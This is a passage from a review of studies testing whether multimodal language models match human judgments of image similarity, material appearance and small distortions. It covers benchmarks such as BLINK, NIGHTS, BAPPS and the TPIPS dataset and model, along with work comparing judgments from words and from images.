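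Seven people judged each item and were right 80.2% of the time. The best of 12 open-weight MLLMs, Qwen3.8 27B from 2026, was right 77.0% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL 32B, from 2025, scored 60.9%, and two versions of LLaVA-1.6, from 2024, were at chance. GPT-4o's result in the earlier material study may therefore be weak evidence of what current models can do.

People and Qwen3.8 had similar overall accuracy, but Qwen3.8 was slightly more accurate than people when the lighting changed (79.9% against 77.3%) and clearly less accurate when the shape changed (74.1% against 83.1%). Items that people found hard were often hard for Qwen3.8 too, with a correlation of about 0.5 in difficulty. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues note that the artificial shapes, such as ridged and bumpy spheres, may explain part of the gap.

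In another task, judges saw two objects and said whether the material was the same, which looked glossier and which looked more metallic. When the material properties differed and people saw a difference in both gloss and metallic look, they still called the material the same 14% of the time. Qwen3.8 did so 39.5% of the time under the same conditions.

The opposite case, in which two objects had the same surface properties but different shapes, is more relevant to similarity. People reported a difference in gloss 36.6% of the time, and Qwen3.8 did so only 22% of the time. People were wrong about the material, but their answers reflected how the objects looked to them, so a model standing in for people would need to make the same mistake.

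### Layout and pose

In 2024, MLLMs had a poor reputation for judging anything beyond what an image shows, partly because of *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024). *BLINK* tests models on 14 visual tasks, including a forced choice about similarity. Across all 14, people were right 95.7% of the time and GPT-4V, the best MLLM at the time, was right 51.3% of the time. Random guessing would score about 38%. These averages also cover jigsaws, depth and camera movement, so they are weak evidence of how well MLLMs judge similarity.

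Even a current score on the similarity task alone would be imprecise. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) points out that *BLINK* has only about 100 examples of each task in each half of the benchmark. A model whose true accuracy is 80% could easily score from 72% to 88% on 100 questions. Wang and colleagues ran larger tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, but they asked about similarity in a named aspect instead of overall similarity.

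Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues made a broader comparison, though with older and smaller models, in *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics* (2024). They tested general MLLMs, embeddings and specially trained measures on the same tasks. They also trained their own models, called UniSim, on several kinds of forced choice at once. The training data included NIGHTS, the dataset behind DreamSim, but not BAPPS, the dataset of distorted patches.

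The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each dataset's label. The BAPPS figures are not comparable with the agreement rates given earlier, which count individual people's votes. In the quality tasks, the judge picks the better-looking of two images. Each odd-one-out item has two images from one broad category and one from another, so the "right" answer depends on category, not on human judgments of similarity.

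| Model | NIGHTS | BAPPS | Image quality | Odd one out by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 0.5B (MLLM) | 58.7 | 52.8 | 53.9 | 33.7 |
| The same model after UniSim training | 89.8 | 70.0 | 87.9 | 24.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B (MLLM) | 91.3 | 67.0 | 78.1 | 61.0 |
| Mantis 8B (MLLM) | 89.5 | 63.8 | 70.7 | 44.1 |
| CLIP, small version | 85.1 | 68.6 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| DreamSim, built on small CLIP | 95.3 | 73.3 | 69.2 | 61.4 |
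| LIQE, built on small CLIP for quality | 77.9 | 68.7 | 88.2 | 60.1 |

On NIGHTS, where the images differ in pose and layout, the two larger MLLMs beat CLIP but not DreamSim. Part of their success may come from such benchmarks being in their training data, a risk that Wang and colleagues point out. On BAPPS, both did slightly worse than CLIP.

UniSim training raised the smallest MLLM's score on NIGHTS from near chance to a good level. It also raised the BAPPS score by 17 percentage points, even though the training included no BAPPS items, so what the model learned also applied to other forced choices between distorted images. But the score on the odd-one-out items fell from chance to well below it. Ghazanfari and colleagues think the likely cause is the change of format, because every training item had two options and these have three. Embeddings do not have this problem because they do not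 depend on the question.

If the furniture shop trained an MLLM on customers' choices between two chairs, the model might get better at that task but worse at answering a question that sounds almost the same. The shop would have to test the trained model again on every question format it planned to use.

### Small distortions

When two candidate images differ only in compression, their objects, materials and layout are almost identical. In *VLIC*, Sargent, Gao and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to judge such pairs while training image-compression software. Gemini was given an original and two reconstructions, A and B, and compared them in words. It then gave a score from −5 (A was much closer to the original) to 5 (B was much closer).

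The researchers asked about each pair twice, swapping A and B the second time, and added the results to cancel out any preference for one position. They repeated this with different random seeds, the starting numbers that make a model's answers vary, and took the majority result. More seeds improved agreement with people up to a point. They settled on three, which meant six questions per pair.

On BAPPS, Gemini agreed with people 69.4% of the time, almost as often as LPIPS (69.6%), a measure fitted to BAPPS. The study reports human agreement of 74.0%, close to the raw BAPPS consensus. After correction, that consensus falls to about 67.4%, and by this figure Gemini did about as well as another person would.

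On 5,401 comparisons of compressed photographs, each judged by at least three people, LPIPS scored 92.3% and Gemini 83.8%, but a single person matched the others only 72.2% of the time. Sargent and colleagues put this down to noise, because people's judgments vary when the reconstructions are so close to the originals.

Noise in people's choices could be enough to explain how Gemini beat the human figure by more than 11 points. Suppose each of three people independently picks the better reconstruction 83% of the time. Any two of them will agree 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of the time, which is what the study found. The majority of the three will pick the better reconstruction 92% of the time, so a measure that always picked it would match the majority on 92% of the items. If the researchers scored the measures against the majority, LPIPS may have done as well as is possible with such noisy choices,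 in which case Gemini had room to improve.

Gemini may also have been answering a slightly different question than people were. It was instructed to give more weight to differences that change the meaning of an image than to differences in texture, while people just chose which image was more similar to the original. LPIPS measures fine detail directly, which may have been closer to what people did.

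For the most similar reconstructions, Gemini sometimes changed its choice when their order changed. In one example with a photograph of a mouse, it chose whichever reconstruction came second. It cited the whiskers and the colour of the nose in one version, then the texture of a flower in the other. Detailed reasons are therefore weak evidence that a model has detected a difference.

Even so, Gemini's judgments helped a little. The researchers trained the compression software only on pairs where Gemini and LPIPS agreed, then asked people to compare its results with those of software trained using LPIPS alone. Adding Gemini raised the software's Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess, by 20 points at the smaller file size and 9 at the larger. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

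Researchers can also study small distortions by measuring the just noticeable difference, the smallest change an observer can detect. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, built a set of 489,065 test images from about 21,600 originals, using distortions, added content and changes in three-dimensional position. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, were much worse than people at detecting these changes.

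In a pilot experiment, researchers changed the contrast of 50 photographs in small steps. Qwen2.5-VL 72B reported a difference in no more than 20% of comparisons in any range of contrast, and several other models reported almost none. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL reported a difference in 75% to 97% of comparisons. A model that always reports a difference would score 100%, so this higher rate does not prove that the smaller model detects more. Including pairs of identical images in the test would show whether a model reports differences that aren't there.

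In *Psychovisual Experimentation Using mLLMs as Observers*, Jenkin, Pillai and colleagues (2026) used paired comparisons, the usual method for human observers, to measure just noticeable differences in sharpness and noise with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the observer. Near the threshold, Gemini's judgments were probabilistic, and less certain for sharpness than for noise.

This variation lets researchers turn a series of either-or answers into a measure of distance. If a model picks the sharper image in 55% of repeated trials for one pair and 90% for another, the second difference is probably larger for that model. Jenkin and colleagues also found that the size of a just noticeable difference grew in proportion to the relative quality of the images. Human senses often follow a similar rule, Weber's law, in which the higher the starting level, the larger a change must be for people to notice it. But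 a model's thresholds can follow the same rule and still be several times larger than people's, so a model standing in for people also has to be compared with human thresholds on the same images.

### Similarity and quality

Sharpness and noise concern image quality, which is different from similarity. If one editor brightens a dull photograph and restores its faded colours, and another leaves it almost untouched, many people would say that the first version looks better and the second looks more like the original. Quality and similarity are easy to confuse because when every change is damage, as in compression, the version that looks best is usually also the one most like the original.

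The UniSim table includes DreamSim, which was trained to judge similarity, and LIQE, which was trained to judge quality. Both start from the same small version of CLIP. DreamSim's training raised the NIGHTS similarity score from 85.1% to 95.3% but added only about two points on quality. LIQE's training added 21 points on quality but lowered the NIGHTS score to 77.9%. High agreement with people about quality is therefore not evidence that a model can judge similarity.

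Studies of image quality can still show how models behave as observers. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that gives the same answer every time also agrees with people. The study used ten scenes, each processed by seven methods for fitting a very wide range of brightness onto an ordinary display. Twenty people had compared the versions in pairs for contrast, colourfulness and overall preference. Six MLLMs judged the same kinds of pairs three times each, and the researchers compared each model's ranking of the seven methods with people's.

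| Model | Contrast: answers that changed between runs | Contrast: correlation with people | Colourfulness: answers that changed between runs | Colourfulness: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.9% | 0.54 | 1.0% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 0.79 | 6.0% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 2.5% | 0.86 | 2.9% | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.4% | 0.75 | 8.9% | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.1 | 6.7% | 0.54 | 7.3% | 0.43 |
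| InternVL3.5 38B | 17.8% | 0.14 | 14.9% | 0.89 |

Claude was the most consistent model on both contrast and colourfulness, but four other models' rankings of the methods by contrast matched people's at least as closely. InternVL was the least consistent on both attributes, yet its ranking by colourfulness was close to people's. For overall preference, GPT-5.2 had the highest correlation with people (0.86), although Claude and Qwen changed fewer answers.

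These correlations are very uncertain because each is based on only seven methods. Even for the measured correlation of 0.86, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.98, so the table cannot show which model is most like people. It does show why repeating a question cannot replace human data. A model that always judges a certain kind of shadow as higher in contrast than people do will make that error in every run.

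The test also measured only whether a model changed its answer when asked an identical question again. Each of the 210 pairs appeared in only one order, so a model that always picked the first image would have looked perfectly consistent. Reversing the order, as Sargent and colleagues did, reveals that kind of error, but it would not reveal a consistent difference between how the model and people weigh visual features.

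### Does agreement fall as differences shrink?

Within a single study, models often agree less with people when the images differ less. Mehmood and colleagues found that on contrast, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed more closely with people in scenes where people saw the seven versions as more distinct. On colourfulness, Gemini showed the same pattern, while Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen agreed well with people throughout. Sargent and colleagues report that Gemini's judgments were less noisy when stronger compression made the reconstructions differ more.

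Across studies, there is no steady fall. One rough way to put different tasks on the same footing is to ask how far a model gets from chance towards the best possible score:

progress = (model's agreement − chance) / (best possible agreement − chance)

On THINGS, the trained Qwen3-VL covers (57.0 − 33.3)/(67.2 − 33.3), or about 70%, of the range between chance and the maximum score. On BAPPS, Gemini 2.5 Flash covers (69.4 − 50)/(79.7 − 50), or about 65%, and the true figure is probably higher because the maximum is inflated. The two results are similar, although the differences between images are far smaller in BAPPS than in THINGS. GPT-4o's score of 47% on materials would cover only about 40% of the range if the maximum were the same as for THINGS, although the differences between materials are larger than those in BAPPS and smaller than those in THINGS.

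These figures come from different models, and only Qwen3-VL had training on the human choices in question, so they cannot settle the matter.

People also agree less with one another as the differences between images shrink, which lowers the best score a model could get. A model that guesses on an ambiguous item therefore does little worse than people do. Errors are more serious when the difference is small but obvious to nearly everyone, as with the distortions that the models in Chen and colleagues' study failed to detect. A clearer test would give one current model only items on which almost everyone agrees, with differences ranging from large to small. If the model's accuracy fell as the differences shrank while people's agreement stayed high, the size of the difference would be the likely cause.

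## Judgments of similarity in a named respect

Most of the experiments so far left judges to decide for themselves what makes two images similar. That can be a problem because people may agree on which of two images is closer to an original in each specific respect, even though neither is simply closer overall. In one item from *tpips 2afc*, a collection of human judgments that Wang and colleagues published, two programs had each placed the same portrait into a scene with purple and blue concert lights. Everyone who gave an answer said that one program's version was closer to the original in face and hair, and everyone said that the other version was closer in clothing.

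An MLLM can be asked to compare images in a named respect, unlike pixel error, LPIPS and DreamSim. Wang and colleagues collected over a million human judgments to test whether MLLMs' answers match people's, and to train a model whose answers match better.

### Making the images and the aspects

Wang and colleagues generated sets of three images that differ in several ways at once, so that the odd one out can change with the aspect being compared. Among three photographs picked at random, one usually differs from the other two in nearly every way, so a model could answer every question correctly while ignoring the aspect it was asked about. To make each set, a small language model took a description, such as a golden retriever in a park, and wrote three versions that varied five to seven visual features. For each feature, two versions matched and one was different, and the model was instructed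 to spread the odd features across the three versions. In the example in the instructions, the first dog is lying down while the others sit, the second is under an overcast sky, and the third is in front of autumn trees. The image generator FLUX.1-dev then turned each description into a picture.

Because image generators don't follow descriptions exactly, the researchers used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to check the list of aspects against the finished images. It removed aspects that did not visibly vary and added differences that the descriptions had not mentioned. Five people then judged each set of three images by dragging each aspect onto the image that differed most in that respect, or onto a "can't tell" box. The researchers also asked which image looked most different overall. They excluded sessions in which someone failed check items that contained the same image twice, and for the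 test set they dropped any aspect that three or more people could not judge.

The dataset has 24,342 triplets, 257,391 combinations of a triplet and an aspect, and 1,044,495 votes. The test set contains 2,000 of the triplets, with 20,782 combinations and 98,039 votes. Each triplet has about ten aspects on average. People saw the whole list of aspects at once, while a model saw one aspect per prompt, so their tasks were not quite the same. Someone who has just chosen the first image for lighting may answer differently about shadows than someone asked only about shadows.

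### How well untrained models agreed with people

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted a similarity score for any two images, so they had the MLLMs rate one pair at a time, from 0 to 10. They asked about every pair in both orders, averaged the two ratings, and worked out each choice from the averages as described earlier. In a separate test, the models saw all three images and chose one directly, as people had. The table shows the agreement rate in each test, where chance is 33.3%.

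| Method | Choice worked out from pairs | Choice among three images |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 46.2% | – |
| DreamSim | 50.5% | – |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 54.5% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding 8B | 58.3% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% | 62.0% |

LPIPS and DreamSim give the same answer whichever aspect is named, yet DreamSim's agreement rate is still 17 points above chance, compared with 25 points for Gemini's pair ratings. An image that looks different overall is often the odd one out in a particular respect too, so overall similarity alone could account for about two-thirds of Gemini's lead over chance. A high agreement rate on named aspects is therefore weak evidence that a model has judged the aspect it was asked about.

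On the question about overall similarity, DreamSim agreed with people 65.1% of the time and LPIPS 53.9%. If all 2,000 triplets included this question, DreamSim's score on the named aspects alone was about 49%. It does poorly on them almost entirely because it cannot take an aspect into account.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini both did better when they saw all three images at once. One possible reason is that whole-number ratings produce ties. If two of the three pairs tie for the highest rating, the ratings do not identify an odd one out, even if the model could have chosen one by looking at the images together. Wang and colleagues treat the three-image test as giving the model an unfair advantage, because they wanted a score for pairs. But the three-image results are the relevant ones for a researcher who wants a model to stand in for people in an odd-one-out task.

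Qwen3-VL-Embedding turns an image and an aspect into a single embedding, without using the other image in the pair. It matched people's judgments about as often as Gemini's pair ratings did, at a far lower cost.

### Re-estimating how much people agree

Wang and colleagues compare these scores with a human consensus of 67.5%, which would put Gemini's pair ratings 9.1 points behind people. The test set has only about 4.72 votes per item, so the correction for small samples explained earlier gives

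C = (4.72 × 0.675 − 1) / (4.72 − 1) ≈ 0.59

This 59% is recalculated from the published totals; Wang and colleagues do not report it. It assumes that every item has the same number of votes, although some items lost votes because people chose "can't tell". If every item with missing votes had lost two of its five, the estimate would fall to 58.4%. It would fall a little further if, as seems likely, people agreed less on the items that some of them could not judge. An exact figure would require correcting each item separately.

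The researchers also discarded the "can't tell" votes, so the consensus describes only those who felt able to answer. People who were unsure would probably have agreed with others less often if forced to choose. The models' scores use the same votes, so the comparison is still fair.

By this estimate, Gemini's pair ratings agree with a randomly chosen person about as often as another person would, and its choices among three images agree slightly more often. With either method, GPT-5.4 agrees slightly less often than another person would. Most of the 9.1-point gap between the best untrained model and people disappears.

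The models may still have plenty of room to improve, because a model can score higher than the consensus. For example, if 75% of people chose the same image on every item and the rest split evenly, the consensus would be about 59%, but a model that always chose the most popular image would score 75%. The highest possible score depends on how opinion splits on each item, and a handful of votes is too few to measure that precisely.

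Wang and colleagues also rescored the models on items where larger and larger majorities of people agreed. Every model agreed with people more often, and the models' ranking stayed the same, but even the best model remained below the human consensus. Some of the models' errors are therefore on items where most people gave the same answer. Training one model raised its score on the same items by several points, which is better evidence that untrained models could improve.

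### Training a model on human judgments

The trained model is called TPIPS, short for text-prompted image perceptual similarity. It starts from Qwen3-VL-Embedding 8B and gives a similarity score for two images in any aspect a user types in. People's votes say which of three images is the odd one out, so training needs a way to turn three pair scores into a prediction about votes. If s₁₂ is the similarity of images 1 and 2 in the named aspect, the predicted probability that people will choose image 3 is

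p₃ = exp(s₁₂/τ) / [exp(s₁₂/τ) + exp(s₁₃/τ) + exp(s₂₃/τ)]

This is the formula that Muttenthaler and colleagues used for embeddings, with an added setting called the temperature, τ. A low temperature makes small differences between scores count for more. The model card for *TPIPS* gives a temperature of 0.05. Suppose the similarities are 0.80 for images 1 and 2, 0.75 for images 1 and 3, and 0.70 for images 2 and 3. The model then predicts that 67% of people will choose image 3, 24% image 2 and 9% image 1. With a temperature of 1, the same scores would give 35%, 33% and 32%.

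Training reduces the penalty

L = −(y₁·log p₁ + y₂·log p₂ + y₃·log p₃)

where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the shares of votes for each image. The penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the vote shares, so TPIPS learns from how people split as well as from which image won, although the agreement rate measures only the second.

The best version of TPIPS agreed with people 64.7% of the time on the odd-one-out test. Wang and colleagues describe this as cutting the gap to human consensus from 9.1 to 2.8 points. The 9.1-point gap is for Gemini's pair ratings. When Gemini chose among three images, it was only 5.5 points below the reported consensus. Measured against the re-estimated consensus of 59%, TPIPS is about six points ahead of a random person.

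One version of TPIPS got most of its improvement from a small part of the training data. It scored 62.8% after training on a fifth of the data, compared with 58.3% for the model it started from. It reached 64.0% with three-fifths of the data and 64.1% with all of it. A smaller version with 2 billion parameters, a quarter as many, scored 63.7%.

Wang and colleagues note that the improvement levels off as the model approaches human consensus. But TPIPS had already passed the corrected figure after training on a fifth of the data. Its score may be near the true maximum for these votes, or its design may be limiting it. For example, the researchers trained only the part of the model that handles language, after finding that adjusting the part that processes images did not help. Collecting new votes from perhaps 20 people per item would give a much better estimate of the maximum.

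### Does it help to see both images together?

Wang and colleagues trained three versions of TPIPS that differ in when the model combines information from the two images. In late fusion, the model processes each image separately, along with an instruction such as "Represent the similarity of the image based on lighting." It produces one embedding per image, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.

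In early fusion, both images and the aspect go into the model as one sequence, and each patch of one image can use information from every patch of the other. Two extra tokens at the end of the sequence each gather information from one image, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two tokens. By design, swapping the images does not change the score, and two identical images always score 1. Ordinary MLLMs guarantee neither property, so their ratings need averaging over both orders. The third version, mid fusion, processes the images separately but compares them at several layers, much as LPIPS does.

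Early fusion scored 64.7% on the odd-one-out test, late fusion 64.1% and mid fusion 63.8%. All three versions had the same starting model and training data, so this is a cleaner comparison than the one in the rock study, where Sanders and colleagues suggested that MLLMs beat embeddings because they see both images together. Here, seeing the images together added less than one percentage point. A person may decide how many prongs a shape has only after seeing its neighbour, but such effects seem to matter little for these images, at least once a model has learned which features people compare.

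Late fusion would be the practical choice for the furniture shop because it needs one pass per photograph instead of one per pair. The shop would still have to process the photographs again for each new aspect, since *TPIPS API reference* warns that embeddings are comparable only if they were made with the same aspect.

Scoring each pair also avoids the trouble that Ghazanfari and colleagues' UniSim model had with questions that offered a different number of options. TPIPS learned from three-option questions, but its pair scores work with any number of images. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to choose directly among three images. It scored 65.0%, slightly more than early fusion, but it cannot give a similarity score for a pair.

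### A test on real image software

A model trained on FLUX images might only have learned how FLUX images vary, so Wang and colleagues built a second test from the outputs of 17 other programs. Seven edit images according to written instructions, three place a person into a new background, three reconstruct a scene and show it from a new viewpoint, and four build a three-dimensional object from one photograph. People saw a reference and two outputs, and chose the output closer to the reference in a named aspect. For edited images, the aspects covered both what the instruction asked to change and what should have stayed the same. People cast 16,249 votes on 4,771 combinations of images and aspect.

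The table gives agreement rates by type of software, where chance is 50%.

| Method | Editing | New background | New viewpoint | 3D object | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 62.2% | 69.4% | 96.9% | 65.9% | 69.5% |
| DreamSim | 63.7% | 67.0% | 96.6% | 75.8% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, pair ratings | 65.5% | 66.5% | 90.8% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, three images | 70.6% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 74.4% | 76.1% |
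| GPT-5.4, pair ratings | 67.0% | 73.8% | 96.8% | 71.3% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4, three images | 69.4% | 78.6% | 96.6% | 78.5% | 77.9% |
| TPIPS, late fusion | 71.2% | 72.1% | 96.6% | 80.0% | 77.9% |
| TPIPS, early fusion | 72.5% | 75.6% | 96.6% | 81.2% | 79.3% |

Wang and colleagues report that they built TPIPS by training a small open embedding model on human judgments, which cut the model's gap to human consensus from 15.8 to 10.0 points. Before training, the model scored 73.5%. GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, did much better than that when it saw all three images, and overall it was only 1.4 points behind the early-fusion version of TPIPS. On portraits in new backgrounds, it beat every version of TPIPS.

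The reported gap implies a human consensus of 89.3%. With about 3.4 votes per item, the correction lowers this to roughly 85%, so both TPIPS and GPT-5.4 still agree with people less often than people agree with each other. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the researchers removed items with tied votes, which raises the estimate of human agreement more than it raises the models' scores.

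The re-estimated gap disappears on the FLUX images but not on real software, so a model that reaches the human level on one may not reach it on the other. The room for improvement also depends on the type of software, and most of it was in editing. For new viewpoints, LPIPS already agreed with people 96.9% of the time, even though it ignores the aspect being judged, which left almost no room for an MLLM to improve on it.

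Some smaller models agreed with people much less when they rated pairs of images than when they saw all three. On new viewpoints, Qwen3-VL 8B's agreement fell from 95.1% to 47.3%, and InternVL3.5 14B's fell from 86.5% to 23.6%. InternVL3.5's score on pairs is far below chance, which means its ratings usually favoured the image people rejected. A model's agreement with people in one format may therefore not hold in the other.

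### Other tests of the trained model

TPIPS also agreed with people more often than its starting model did on older tests that ask only about overall similarity, although Wang and colleagues did not train it on those tests. With late fusion, agreement on NIGHTS rose from 87.9% to 94.0%, close to DreamSim's 96.2%. On BAPPS it rose from 65.2% to 67.3%, compared with 68.4% for LPIPS. On the overall question in Wang and colleagues' own test set, TPIPS reached 66.5% and DreamSim 65.1%.

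That 66.5% is slightly higher than the same model's 64.1% across all the questions. The scores therefore show no sign that people agree less with each other when nobody tells them what to compare, which might lower a model's agreement with them. Naming an aspect changes which answer is popular, but it may not make people agree more, perhaps because a phrase such as "lighting warmth" also leaves room for interpretation.

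In a test on 48 images that combine four objects, four backgrounds and three artistic styles, training made searches for the same object more accurate but searches for the same style less accurate. The object score rose from 56.5 to 81.6, where 100 is perfect, while the style score fell from 90.6 to 81.4. The correct answers in this test are known labels, not people's judgments, so the lower style score does not necessarily mean that TPIPS agrees less with people about style. Still, a user who cares mainly about style has reason to compare TPIPS with the untrained model first.

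### Newer models on gloss and material

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer their makers' latest models. The material study by Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues provides more recent evidence, especially from the task in which people and models compared the material, gloss and metallic look of two objects.

A model can be more accurate than people and still be a poor substitute for them. Qwen3.8 27B was right about whether the materials matched 68.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% for people, but its answers agreed only weakly with theirs, at 0.17 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On the simpler matching task, the model was slightly less accurate than people, but the agreement was much higher, at 0.46.

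Qwen3.8 matched people better on how lighting affects gloss. When two objects had the same surface properties but different lighting, people picked one as glossier 62.8% of the time, and the model did so about as often. Its answers also largely matched people's on which lighting made objects look glossiest. Differences in shape affected the model's answers less than people's. They led people to report a difference in how metallic the objects looked 25.7% of the time, but led the model to do so only 9.7% of the time. Even when a model is asked about one aspect of an image, other properties may not influence its answer as they influence people's.

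When there were six candidates and up to two correct matches, people picked exactly the right set in 21% of trials, and Qwen3.8 did so in 11%. Most of the models chose too many candidates in 40% to 50% of trials, compared with 30% for people. A shop that asks an MLLM for "all the chairs with similar legs" may get a longer list than customers would make, even if the model is good at choosing between two chairs.

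### When one aspect leaks into another

The main weakness Wang and colleagues found in TPIPS is that it cannot completely separate the named aspect from the kind of object shown. When the aspect was the number of objects, TPIPS scored a picture of two ducks as more similar to other pictures of two ducks than to pictures of two other things. But it gave a much lower score to a picture with a different number of ducks, so the aspect had some effect. For image search, the researchers reduced the problem by subtracting 0.3 times the overall similarity from the similarity in the named aspect.

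Results in *World Editing* (2026) may show the same weakness. Its benchmark uses TPIPS to check game textures made by AI agents, once for style and once for meaning. For Minecraft, the agents' average margins on style ranged from 0.027 below the pass mark to 0.001 above it, but each agent's margins on the two checks differed by no more than 0.005. This could be because agents that draw well do well on both checks, or because both scores mostly measure overall resemblance.

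When a study draws conclusions about one aspect of images, it matters more if differences in other aspects affect the score. *T-DIG* (2026) uses TPIPS to measure how much a set of generated images varies in a requested respect, such as lighting or pose. If differences between objects lower the similarity score for lighting, a set of different objects under identical light will seem to have varied lighting.

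Another problem is that a model's average score can vary more between kinds of image than people's ratings do. *StyleJudge* (2026) reports on a fine-tuned model that scores how well software has repainted a picture in a given artistic style. The model's average score ranged from 2.7 for pop art to 7.8 for watercolour, while people's average ratings stayed between 4.8 and 6.4. Someone relying on the model's scores would conclude that the software was far better at watercolour than at pop art, which people's ratings do not support. Within a style, the model's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.37. Only one person rated each picture, so noise in the human ratings could explain much of why the correlation was not higher.

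The way Wang and colleagues built their dataset also limits it. All of the images in the main set are synthetic, and the descriptions behind them came from a collection of mostly attractive, carefully composed scenes. Wang and colleagues used language models to propose the aspects, so the list may leave out differences that people notice and models miss. The benchmark would then contain few questions about those differences, which would make models look better than they are. The annotators came from the crowdsourcing sites Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific and do not represent all viewers; an interior designer, for example, might judge the legs of a chair quite differently.

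None of the reported scores is limited to items on which most people chose one image for the aspect and another for overall similarity. Researchers could calculate such a score from the published votes. A model that ignored the aspect would tend to choose the wrong image on these items, so it would score well below a model that followed the question.

The furniture shop could use the same idea for chair legs by asking customers which of two chairs looks more like a third overall and which has legs more like the third's. It would then test the MLLM on the sets of three chairs for which the two answers differ. The licence for TPIPS allows only noncommercial research, so the shop would have to use a general MLLM or train its own model.

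## Experiments that compare judging from images with judging from words

A model that rates two chairs as similar may have compared how they look, or it may have recognised both as chairs and relied on the word. Things with the same name tend to look alike, so both methods often give the same rating. The difference matters to the furniture shop because every candidate it compares is already called a chair. Several experiments have tested how well words alone can reproduce people's similarity judgments, and whether models still compare images well when words don't help.

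### How far words go

In 2022, Marjieh and colleagues used crowd workers' descriptions of photographs to predict similarity. The descriptions covered six sets of 120 photographs: animals, cars, fruit, vegetables, furniture and mixed objects. Each photograph had about 15 descriptions.

Short labels predicted similarity better than the descriptions did. The researchers compared the labels using word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with related meanings, and fitted weights to people's judgments. The labels explained 63% of the variance on held-out images, compared with 46% for the descriptions and 49% for features from an image-recognition network.

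The advantage of labels varied a lot between sets. Labels explained 86% of the variance for cars and the network explained 58%, but for fruit they explained 38% and 36%, and for animals the network explained slightly more. For furniture, labels explained 63% and the network 35%. The furniture labels distinguish a recliner from a chair, but they could not distinguish between 40 photographs all labeled "chair". Marjieh and colleagues also looked at pairs for which words and image features gave very different predictions. They suggest that people attend to simple visual features when objects are unfamiliar and neglect them when they know what they are looking at.

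In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) had 63 people judge the similarity of 100 natural scenes, once from photographs and once from one-sentence captions. Participants arranged the photographs or captions on a screen by similarity, in two sessions at least a week apart. Some started with the photographs and others with the captions. Averaged over everyone, the distances between photographs correlated at 0.78 with the distances between their captions. The two sets of distances also overlapped substantially when the researchers used only first sessions, so memories of the photographs cannot explain all of the overlap.

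Individual arrangements of photographs correlated with individual arrangements of captions at only 0.16 on average. If the two kinds of arrangement are equally noisy, these figures imply that two people's arrangements of the photographs would correlate at only about 0.19. Switching from pictures to captions therefore reduced the correlation little compared with switching from one person to another. However, the 100 scenes come from a set chosen for variety of meaning, which makes them easier to tell apart by their captions.

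In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the similarity of pitches, loudness levels, colours, consonants, tastes and musical instruments from text alone. Each colour, for example, appeared as a hex code, the notation that web pages use (pure red is #FF0000). The prompt included three pairs with people's ratings as examples, and the researchers averaged ten ratings per pair.

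GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.84 for colour and 0.57 for consonants. Of the three models, GPT-3.5 did best on loudness (0.89), taste (0.54) and instruments (0.42). Only GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text. Its lead over the average of the other two was about the same for colour (0.15), where images might be expected to help most, as for pitch and taste (both 0.16) and consonants (0.14). The researchers conclude that better training on text explains the improvement.

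They then gave GPT-4 the same 14 colours in four forms. Its similarity ratings had a correlation with people's of 0.84 from hex codes, 0.79 from precise colour names such as "electric ultramarine", 0.77 from images of the colours, and 0.53 from words that other people associated with each colour. The images were at a disadvantage because that prompt contained no example ratings and the model rated each pair only once. The human ratings are a classic dataset that may have been in the models' training data. The result shows that words can convey most of the information people use to compare 14 well-separated colours, but it is weak evidence about similar shades that share a name.

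If a judge relies on names, any naming mistakes also affect its judgements. When the researchers gave GPT-4 hex codes for 330 standard colours and a list of 15 names, "turquoise" was its most frequent answer for 46 of the colours, but people's most frequent answer for only 15.

### Turing RSA

Ogg and colleagues compared similarity judgments from words with judgments from images, using the same objects and models. Their method, Turing RSA, combines representational similarity analysis with a "Turing experiment", in which a language model plays a group of participants over repeated runs. They made up 24 participants by combining eight surnames with three titles, such as "Ms. Olson" and "Dr. Kim", and told the model at the start of each run which participant to play.

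The word test used 67 names of people, animals, natural things and manufactured objects. Eight people had used a slider to rate how related the words in every pair were. GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with theirs at 0.740, GPT-4o mini's at 0.736, GPT-4's at 0.696 and GPT-3.5's at 0.456. GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, reached 0.643, only about 0.10 below GPT-4o.

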